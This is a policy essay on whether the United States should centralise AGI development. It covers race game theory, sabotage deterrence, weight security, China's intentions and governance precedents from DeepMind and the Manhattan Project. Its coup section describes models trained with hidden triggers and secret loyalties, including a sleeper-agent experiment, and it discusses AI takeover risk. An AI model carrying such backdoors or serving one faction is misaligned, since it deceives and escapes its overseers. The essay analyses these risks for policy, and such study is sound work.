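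The same beliefs also imply that the project is more likely to lose control of its own AI. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to keep up, and such quick improvement leaves little time to find out whether methods of control still work. A system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's too. Even if the project kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

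Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, so the country would have no need to race them. The country might hide its progress, but that would be hard for a project that uses so much electricity and so many chips. Or its rivals might think they could still win. This may be true today, since Chinese models are only months behind American ones. But a race that close leaves no time for extra safety work, and a merger that gave the United States a long lead would remove China's reason to hold back.

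The argument applies only to people who expect superintelligence to be decisive. It doesn't apply to someone who wants the United States to lead in AI as it leads in aircraft engines, but that person doesn't need a Manhattan Project either. The argument also assumes that governments understand the stakes, which is doubtful. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely, but also make governments less careful with their own AI.

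### Which beliefs lead to a race?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries are stuck in a race. Each country in their model chooses a cautious or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

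Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. Two cautious countries can each expect 6. If only the United States races, it can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 and China can expect 4, each less the cost c. The tables show the results when c is 1 and when c is 3.

| Small danger (c = 1) | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is cautious | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

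*A prisoner's dilemma. The American payoff comes first in each pair.*

| Larger danger (c = 3) | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is cautious | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

*A trust dilemma. The American payoff comes first in each pair.*

When the danger is small, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 7 rather than 6 if China is cautious, and 5 rather than 3 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 5, though both would get 6 if they were cautious. When the danger is larger, each country prefers caution if it expects the other to be cautious (6 rather than 5), and racing if it expects the other to race (3 rather than 1). Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma like this second case, not a prisoner's dilemma.

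In the RAND model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when c is greater than

(0.5 − x) × (A − B),

which is 2 in this example. So leaders who think the winner will gain a great deal more than the loser, that hurrying greatly improves their chances, and that the danger is modest are in a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who think the danger is greater than what they would gain by hurrying are in a trust dilemma.

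A trust dilemma can still end in a race, because with these numbers caution is the better choice only if a country thinks the chance that the other will be cautious is above 2/c. That threshold is 67% if c is 3 and 20% if c is 10. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, where mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a mutual race, 11% is enough. They conclude that countries could rely on imperfect ways of checking on each other. This follows if both governments think the danger is enormous, but if they think it only slightly outweighs the prize, each needs to be nearly certain that the other will be cautious.

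Leaders in both countries also have to hold the right beliefs. If American leaders think c is 1 and Chinese leaders think it is 3, the United States will race regardless, and China will race because the United States does. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to the belief that produces a prisoner's dilemma.

In another version of the model, restraint is easier to agree on while AGI still seems some way off. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. When c is 1, two cautious countries will stay cautious only if each earns more from ordinary AI that way than it would by being the only one to race. The difference has to be at least 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and at least 1 if the chance is 50%.

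Oddly, in the RAND model, racing is always the best reply to a rival that races, however great the danger, because the harm is the same whether one country races or both do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a country reduce the danger by pausing, even if its rival carries on. Its model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and allows the harm from a catastrophe to be many times greater than the value of winning. If it is ten times greater, the expected harm is 1.5 times the value of winning. Both countries in this model pause, without having to trust each other, when the expected harm is high enough, but both tend to race when it is low or when they are almost level.

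Roussel and colleagues also find cases where the leader pauses and the follower doesn't, because the follower sees a chance to overtake. This is a problem for plans like Aschenbrenner's, in which a national project builds up a lead and then uses it to pause for safety work. The pause could tempt the rival to speed up.

In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also found that taking shared catastrophic risks into account could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel and colleagues think fear of such risks is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, and polls in which 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But these are mostly the views of researchers and American voters, while the models concern what leaders in Washington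 and Beijing believe.

### Could rivals sabotage the project?

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no great power would let another gain sole control of superintelligence. They think each would be deterred from trying because it would know that its rivals could sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked.

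A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a country would act before its rival's project succeeded. It would start with spying and covert hacking, and move to open cyberattacks or missiles if those failed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They think AI projects are easy targets at present because large data centres give off too much heat to hide underground, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt.

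They want governments to make the threat more predictable. Rivals would discuss which kinds of AI development they would not tolerate, agree on escalating responses that start with mild ones, and avoid fortifying their data centres so heavily that they seem to be preparing to seek dominance. A Manhattan Project of AI, with its guarded site and its aim of building artificial general intelligence first, is close to the opposite of these recommendations.

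The plan depends on each country knowing how far the other has got. Jason Ross Arnold doubts they could, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but satellites can't see a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress might also be too fast, or spread across too many laboratories, for analysts to track. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal from the rival too, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as an attack.

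False alarms could be common even if intelligence agencies were good at their work. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is secretly making a bid for superintelligence, and that agencies would detect 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of cases where there was no bid. In 1,000 such situations, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the resulting attacks would hit a rival that was not making a bid.

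Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence about rivals would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that a country that fears sabotage has a motive to accept inspections, which would make mistakes less likely. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that inspections would start in time.

Critics also ask what exactly would trigger an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from a research institute that wants to halt superintelligence development, argues that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at AI that conducts AI research with full autonomy. They also think vague lines can work. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how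 severe an attack would have to be.

Their line would be hard to monitor in practice, because a foreign analyst would struggle to tell a laboratory that had automated 90% of its work from one that had automated all of it. Yet automating the last tenth could turn steady progress into an intelligence explosion. David Abecassis, one of the critics, argues that the explosion might then take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years under most projections, and that governments could agree on an earlier line if they had to.

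The threat of sabotage also might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND point out that a country that gives in loses its project, which is roughly what it would lose if it carried on and was sabotaged. It might as well carry on, since the sabotage could fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These are reasons to expect the threat to delay a project more than deter it. To make a country give up, its rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, probably war.

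Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which the two countries might fight over anyway.

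The disagreement about MAIM is largely about what governments would do if nobody had proposed it. If they would attack a rival's project anyway, it is better for them to say in advance what would provoke them. But if most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, persuading them that building it is an act of war might create the danger that MAIM was meant to manage.

### Is one site easier to protect?

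A rival could also steal the model. A 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which Katzke and Futerman cite, defines five levels of security for model weights according to the attackers each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
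| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

A government that believed its future depended on superintelligence would make stealing it a top priority, so a Manhattan Project of AI would need level 5 security. That would mean keeping very few copies of the weights, all on machines with no internet connection, and letting only a handful of closely vetted and monitored people near them. Nevo and colleagues did not think a company could do this without its government's help.

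Security at this level has drawbacks. A company can't serve millions of customers from machines it has cut off from the internet, and Katzke and Futerman expect surveillance to deter some of the best researchers. No rule can fully prevent bribery, blackmail or a change of heart, as Klaus Fuchs showed at Los Alamos. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that security could keep out a superpower.

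A merger would still help against theft. Suppose a foreign agency has a 30% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one company. If five companies have models of similar quality, the agency needs to succeed only once, and its chance of doing so is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If the five merge, its chance falls to 30%. The agency would probably try harder against a single target, but it would have to nearly triple its chance of success to be as well off as before.

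A project at a single site is easier to disable in an attack than one spread across several. If a missile strike or cyberattack has a 50% chance of disabling each of five sites, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all five is about 3%. The project could spread its data centres around the country, but each would need a copy of the weights, which would bring back some of the risk of theft.

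Katzke and Futerman think the project faces a dilemma. If rivals can steal from it, they can keep up, and the project has funded their AI as well as its own. If they can't, they have more reason to attack. Better security would protect the lead but could make war more likely, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja don't want countries to make their projects too hard to disrupt.

### Is China racing to AGI?

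Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if its AI policy is driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be doing this. They do not see the secrecy or tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public China neither talks nor behaves as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people linked to the United States have created almost all of the narrative that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes there is a race.

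China's published plans support this view. A 2017 plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030, and the "AI Plus" programme of 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through industry and public services, but neither is a plan to build AGI first. Chinese developers also give away the weights of some of their best models, which suggests they are not pursuing a monopoly.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used the announcement to argue that an American pause would give China the advantage. Alibaba's $53 billion is about a twelfth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. If one company's roadmap shows that a country is racing, then the United States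 was already racing, because American companies have had such plans for years.

The Chinese state does have at least one crash programme. In December 2025 Reuters reported on a secret, state-led effort to build the machines that make the most advanced chips, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The comparison is looser here because the goal is chips, not AGI. China would want its own chips even if it had no plans to race for AGI, because the United States keeps restricting its supply. But it would have to secure that supply before it could race, so the programme gives it the option of racing later.

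China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. That slightly weakens Rendall and colleagues' point about the lack of controls. But the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, so the controls would fall far short of the secrecy of a weapons programme.

A month later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay doesn't commit the government to any policy, and a government that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. Still, if Chinese leaders believe the essay, they put a high value on c, and they might hold back if they thought the United States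 would too.

China seems to be racing to make chips and put AI to use, and a few of its companies want to build superintelligence. There is no good public evidence that its government is racing to AGI. That could change quickly, and, as Rendall and colleagues point out, American talk of a race could contribute.

### How could a country tell?

Governments have wrongly believed they were in a race before. *Are you really in a race?* (2022), by Haydn Belfield, who then worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, describes two groups of brilliant, well-meaning people who thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy. The scientists who launched the atomic bomb project feared a German bomb, and American analysts in the late 1950s feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

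After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst at RAND, worked long hours on ways to survive a surprise attack. But the Soviet leadership had decided in 1958 against building such missiles in large numbers. In September 1961, American intelligence counted four, using satellite photographs. The United States had about 40 and was building toward a thousand.

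Belfield concludes that the main effect of both efforts was to speed up dangerous technology on one side only. He thinks it was reasonable to prepare for the worst given what people knew in 1939 or 1957, but a mistake to carry on once the evidence had changed. The two cases show that intelligent people with access to secrets can be wrong about a race for years. But two cases chosen to make a point can't show how often fears of a race are wrong, and some races have been real, such as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union to build the hydrogen bomb.

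The fear lasted partly because the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, produced some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Few people outside government could check them because the evidence was secret. AI companies that warn about China while asking for lighter regulation are in a somewhat similar position, although outsiders can at least test Chinese models themselves.

A real race to AGI would probably leave the same signs as a secret state project, such as chips that can't be accounted for, researchers who stop publishing and fewer new models on sale. A government that had decided to win might also refuse inspections it had once been willing to discuss. No single sign would prove much, since companies also keep secrets from one another, but several together would be hard to explain any other way. China has so far shown few of these signs.

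A Chinese analyst who applied similar tests to the United States would find more to worry about. An official commission has recommended a race to AGI, the president has compared a science programme to the Manhattan Project and set up a Super Intelligence Force, and the government restricts China's access to chips. Even if the analyst knew that neither the programme nor the force is a project to build AGI, they could still assume, as Arthur Compton mistakenly did in 1942, that the other side must be racing.

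A government that can't tell whether it is in a race could begin with measures that would be useful either way. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new weapons that AI might give its enemies, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. These precautions would help against the more gradual threats that most strategists expect to come first, though they might not protect a country from a superintelligence that could disarm it overnight. They would also give China much less reason to start a race of its own.

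## Who would oversee a single project, and who could abuse it?

DeepMind's founders spent about seven years trying to stop Google from having sole control of any AGI they built. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* gives the fullest account. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, so the book is detailed but relies heavily on one participant's memory.

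### How DeepMind tried to bind Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the sale agreement promised an ethics board. A safety board met at SpaceX in 2015 and, by most accounts, never met again. Two of the people at that meeting, Musk and Hoffman, were about to back OpenAI. Hassabis wanted members who took AGI seriously, but most influential people who did in 2015 also wanted to help build it. There was also no AGI to govern yet, so Google lost nothing by letting the board lapse.

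The founders also proposed a "3-3-3" board, with three seats for DeepMind, three for Google and three for independent outsiders. Either side would have needed the votes of at least two outsiders to overrule the other. Talks about greater independence, under the name Project Mario, went on through 2016 and 2017.

AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 had made DeepMind the most admired AI laboratory in the world, and its researchers could easily have found work elsewhere. If they had left with the founders, Google would have kept the code and lost most of the people who understood it. But the departing staff would have lost access to the processors that Hassabis had sold the company to get. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, and nearly all of its income came from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Few investors would have covered such losses for a laboratory with no product.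 Google also kept full control while the talks went on, so it didn't have to refuse.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended talks with DeepMind about greater autonomy the month before. One of the founders' proposals was a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such a powerful technology. Instead, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

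Timing also worked against them. Promising to give up control of AGI is easy for an owner while AGI seems remote, which may be why Google could do so in 2014. As AGI gets closer, the owner has more to lose by keeping the promise, and so has a strong reason to reinterpret it. A promise like this probably has to be legally binding from the start and enforceable by someone outside the company.

OpenAI's experience shows that a board's legal power may not be enough to control a company. Its nonprofit board had the authority DeepMind's founders had wanted for their own board, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's compute, offered to hire anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. At both companies,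 people who had the staff's support or owned the computers could outlast a board without either.

### Congress, the scientists and the bomb

Elected leaders, courts and a legislature would have authority over a state project. They had authority over the Manhattan Project too, but few of the politicians and judges knew it existed.

Congress paid for the atomic bomb without knowing what it was buying, because the army hid the money under broad budget headings for engineering and production. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating wasteful war spending, asked about the Hanford plant, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Stimson told a few House leaders about the bomb in February 1944 and a few senators that June. Five members of the House committee that approved the money visited Oak Ridge in May 1945, after one of them had threatened to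 question the spending in public. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

That May, Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a civilian group, to advise on the bomb and on atomic energy after the war. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the committee's four scientific advisers were not full members and that their advice was not binding. They were Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, and three of the four ran project laboratories.

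Some of the scientists at Chicago disagreed with where the decision was heading. On 11 June 1945, a committee under the physicist James Franck finished a report arguing that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust and start an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Five days later the four advisers replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. The most popular option, chosen by 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. The wording was so vague that officials could read it as support for an attack.

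Szilard then collected 70 signatures, including his own, for a petition urging the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy. Groves held it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was in Europe and probably never saw it before the bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later. Groves already distrusted Szilard. He had put him under surveillance and, in 1942, had tried to have him interned as an enemy alien.

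The petition might not have changed Truman's mind, and the signatories may have been wrong. But the arrangement was a hopeless way to handle dissent, because the scientists' only approved route to the president ran through the officer whose plan they were questioning, and he controlled when their petition arrived.

Joseph Rotblat's resignation had even less effect. When he asked to leave Los Alamos in late 1944, security officers confronted him with a file of allegations that he planned to give secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of the file was false, and they let him go on condition that he did not discuss his reasons with his colleagues. In an open laboratory, his departure might have started an argument about whether to continue the project without a German rival.

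Civilian control came after the war. The War Department backed a bill in October 1945 that would have let serving officers run atomic energy, with heavy penalties for leaks. Scientists lobbied hard against it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, instead gave the weapons, the factories and all fissile material to a commission of five civilians appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It also created a joint committee of 18 members of Congress and required the commission to keep them "fully and currently informed". The commission took over on 1 January 1947, nearly 17 months after Hiroshima.

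This gave civilians real power, but their control was neither open nor independent. The same law made information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and stopped the United States from sharing such information with the British, who had been partners in the project. The commission also promoted nuclear power while judging whether it was safe. Congress ended that conflict of interest only in 1974, when it gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

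Congress could wait until 1946, after the war, to decide who should oversee the bomb because the bomb did nothing on its own and the country's institutions were still intact. If an AGI project goes wrong or someone misuses it, there may be no later opportunity to set up oversight.

### How a few people could seize power

Groves could not have used the atomic bomb to take over the United States. He would have needed aircrews to drop it, soldiers to hold the cities and officials to run the government, and any of them could have refused. Rulers have always depended on such cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

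In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a protection against abuse of power, because a leader may no longer need many people's cooperation if AI systems can do the work of soldiers, analysts and administrators. They describe three ways this could become dangerous.

A leader might openly replace people with AI that obeys only that leader. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. The chance that at least one refuses is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If 20 copies of one model did those jobs, and the model also had a 10% chance of refusing, the copies would probably all give the same answer, so the chance of any refusal would be close to 10%. Armed forces usually adopt new machines gradually and for good reasons, so the protection that officers' refusals provide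 might disappear without anyone noticing.

The loyalty could also be secret. Someone with enough access to the training process could train a model to behave normally until it received a certain signal, and then serve that person. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A secretly loyal model could help train its successors and pass the loyalty on to every later system in government and the armed forces.

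Auditors can sometimes find hidden aims in a model. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model in which other researchers had planted one. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The exercise was small and the aim was not designed to hide from experts, but the result suggests that outside inspectors would need much more access than a customer has.

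The last danger is that a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. The group could use it while nobody else had the means to resist, or even to understand what was happening. AI companies' best internal models are already ahead of the ones they sell, and when software progress is fast, a gap of a few months could be enough to give a small group this advantage.

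These dangers require capabilities that AI doesn't yet have, or has only in part. AI can't hold a city without robots or drones, which somebody has to build. A plotter would also have to trust the AI completely, since few people would be left to check it, and the AI might seize power for itself. Davidson and colleagues' argument implies that safety research would remove this last obstacle if it made AI reliably obedient. Successful alignment would make AI much safer in the hands of a decent government, but also much more useful to anyone planning a coup. It therefore matters whether a model obeys whoever is in charge or refuses illegal orders even from them.

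They recommend rules that forbid AI to help with a coup, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to any capability that could be used in a coup. Armed forces could also buy AI from several developers, so that one corrupted model would not control everything. A single project makes most of this harder. There would be only one model to buy and fewer outsiders with the skills to audit it, and the project's head and the head of state would work closely together.

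### Forethought's case against one project

Forethought, the research organisation behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, also published the best-known analysis of the whole trade-off, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It weighs how a merger would affect racing, security against theft, and the concentration of power.

Forethought expects a merger to reduce competition between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race one another, and regulation could also slow down companies that stay separate. A merger would also lose some benefits of competition, such as companies checking each other's models and publishing safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling compute might lengthen the American lead and give the United States time to pause, but bureaucracy could erase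 the gain, and China might merge its own developers in response. A government that had sold the project to voters as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a large lead.

A single project might not be more secure either. It could be easier to defend, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep dangerous models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and motive to try harder to steal them.

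Forethought is fairly sure of the direction of only one effect, which is that a merged project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any single company, no Western competitor to expose its misconduct, and closer ties to the government, because a president has time to work closely with one project but not with five. The public would also get less out of AI, because competing companies have to sell their best systems soon and cheaply, while a monopoly could keep them for itself.

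A government could design the project to limit these effects, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or by forbidding it to lobby or buy media companies. But competing companies have to sell their models to survive, whereas a monopoly would sell them only because of a policy that could later change. Forethought has not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become very powerful.

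It concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of the power it would concentrate, but that the question is very uncertain and nobody should be confident that a merger would be good. It also argues that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. A good single project might do only the basic training and safety tests, and share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. If there were several projects, a good arrangement might require a central body's approval before anyone trained a much more capable model.

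Whether a merger is worthwhile depends partly on how likely AI itself is to take over. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and says that higher estimates could change its conclusion. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, the merger removes two percentage points of risk and adds three, which makes it harmful overall, but if the risk starts at 50%, the merger removes ten points and adds three. Much of the disagreement about centralisation may stem from different estimates of the takeover risk, although it also matters whether a merger would reduce that risk at all, which Forethought doubts.

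Forethought rejects the view that a merger will happen eventually, which leads some people to favour one now so that a good version is ready. Rising costs should reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can share the revenue and both make money. If each spends $100 billion on training, they need a little over $200 billion in revenue between them. A government can also protect its interests through contracts, without owning anything. If one company began to build a large lead, the government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one (effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this would limit the company's lead to about a year.

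One reply is that several unaccountable companies are not much better than one unaccountable project, a point Hastings-Woodhouse makes in passing. A handful of powerful companies already train all the leading models, and the public did not elect their chief executives. A state project would at least have inspectors, a budget that Congress had to approve, and a leader whom voters could remove. The three dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe also apply to companies, where staff might find it easier to plant a hidden loyalty than civil servants under constant surveillance.

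This reply shows that the present arrangement is dangerous, but not that a merger would improve it. Companies that don't answer to the public still restrain one another while none is far ahead, and in late 2026 the leading two are days or weeks apart. If one of them automated its research and left the rest behind, the public would be protected by neither competition nor democratic control. Forethought's case against a merger therefore holds while the race is close, but would need rethinking if one company pulled far ahead.

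### Safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single US project less dangerous if it happens, but takes no position on whether it should. She draws on interviews with experts and on precedents from nuclear power, aviation and manufacturing. She promises four priorities but names only three. She says the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, so that it doesn't find out too late that it can't control what it is building. It should remain able to slow down if safety requires it, even though the government will have started the project to move fast. And it should decide early what to do with AGI, including how to use the advantage without violence or provoking an attack. She admits that this last task may be impossible.

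The first of her seven features is a way to get bad news to the people in charge. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever effective compute grew by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI was already using a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's rule would trigger six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. More frequent reports reveal surprises sooner but take up more of researchers' time.

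For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could put their case to a three-person panel, anonymously through a representative if they wished, and appeal if they lost. Szilard had no such process. The law would also have to change, because it protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", and an AI researcher might have only a reasonable suspicion. Wider protection would bring more false alarms and give more people a legal excuse to reveal secrets.

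The most ambitious feature would let any member of staff pause a training run through one duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior officials would have to approve each extension. Toyota similarly lets any worker stop a production line by pulling a cord. A spy or an angry employee could also stop the run, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage.

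The project would also have to stop at fixed points, such as before and after training and before using a model internally, until its staff showed a board that continuing was safe. American reactor designers must similarly show that a severe core accident is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make such a case for AI much more capable than today's, so a project that followed this rule would probably have to stop until the science improved. A government afraid of losing a race would be tempted to drop the rule at that point.

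The board would consist of civilian technical experts with legal power to forbid training or use, and the riskiest decisions would need a supermajority. Its decisions would be binding, unlike the advice of the Interim Committee's scientists. But experts in catastrophic AI risk are scarce, and many would already be working for the project. A strong board would also be another small group with great power, so Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it to questions of technical safety. She concedes that these are hard to separate from other questions, since how much risk to accept depends partly on how close a rival seems.

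Two other bodies would give it information. Internal auditors would look for flaws in the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Separating this team from the people who manage the risk makes it harder to skew an estimate to suit a decision, but it can also stop the two groups from talking. The estimates would be rough because there is no established way to calculate such a risk.

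An intelligence division, separate from the builders, would track rivals and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war, or an attempted coup inside the project. Tracking rivals should reduce the danger of racing against one that isn't racing, as the Manhattan Project did with Germany. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting the division in the Pentagon, which would separate it from the builders' interests but not from those of the armed forces, which were a problem during the missile-gap scare.

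She also wants a national laboratory to develop ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement, including chips that block forbidden work. Such checks would make it possible to stop without simply trusting China. One group thinks 18 months of concentrated work could produce convincing prototypes of these tools, while RAND expects their development and deployment to take several years.

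The last feature is a plan for automated research, with a limit on how much AI may speed up the project. If research goes 30 times as fast, each month's work may take people 30 times as many hours to review. If the project can't find those hours, it will approve work that nobody has read. The limit keeps people in control but gives up the speed that would make a lead decisive.

These features would do more to prevent accidents than abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse says that the concentration of power is outside her scope, and most of her safeguards work only if the president does not interfere with them. The president would nominate the board and could order the project to pause. Two of the institutions she uses as models had proved fragile before her paper came out. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies. A judge later ruled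 the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate those who sued. That June Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could write stronger protections for an AI board, but a president who controlled AGI might be able to ignore them.

### Oversight of private developers now

No federal law yet sets safety rules specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest of them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

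The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing powers to investigate AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and Axios later reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive business practices works well against a company that misleads its customers about safety, but poorly against one that is honest about building something dangerous.

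By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a companion proposal from the same day, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

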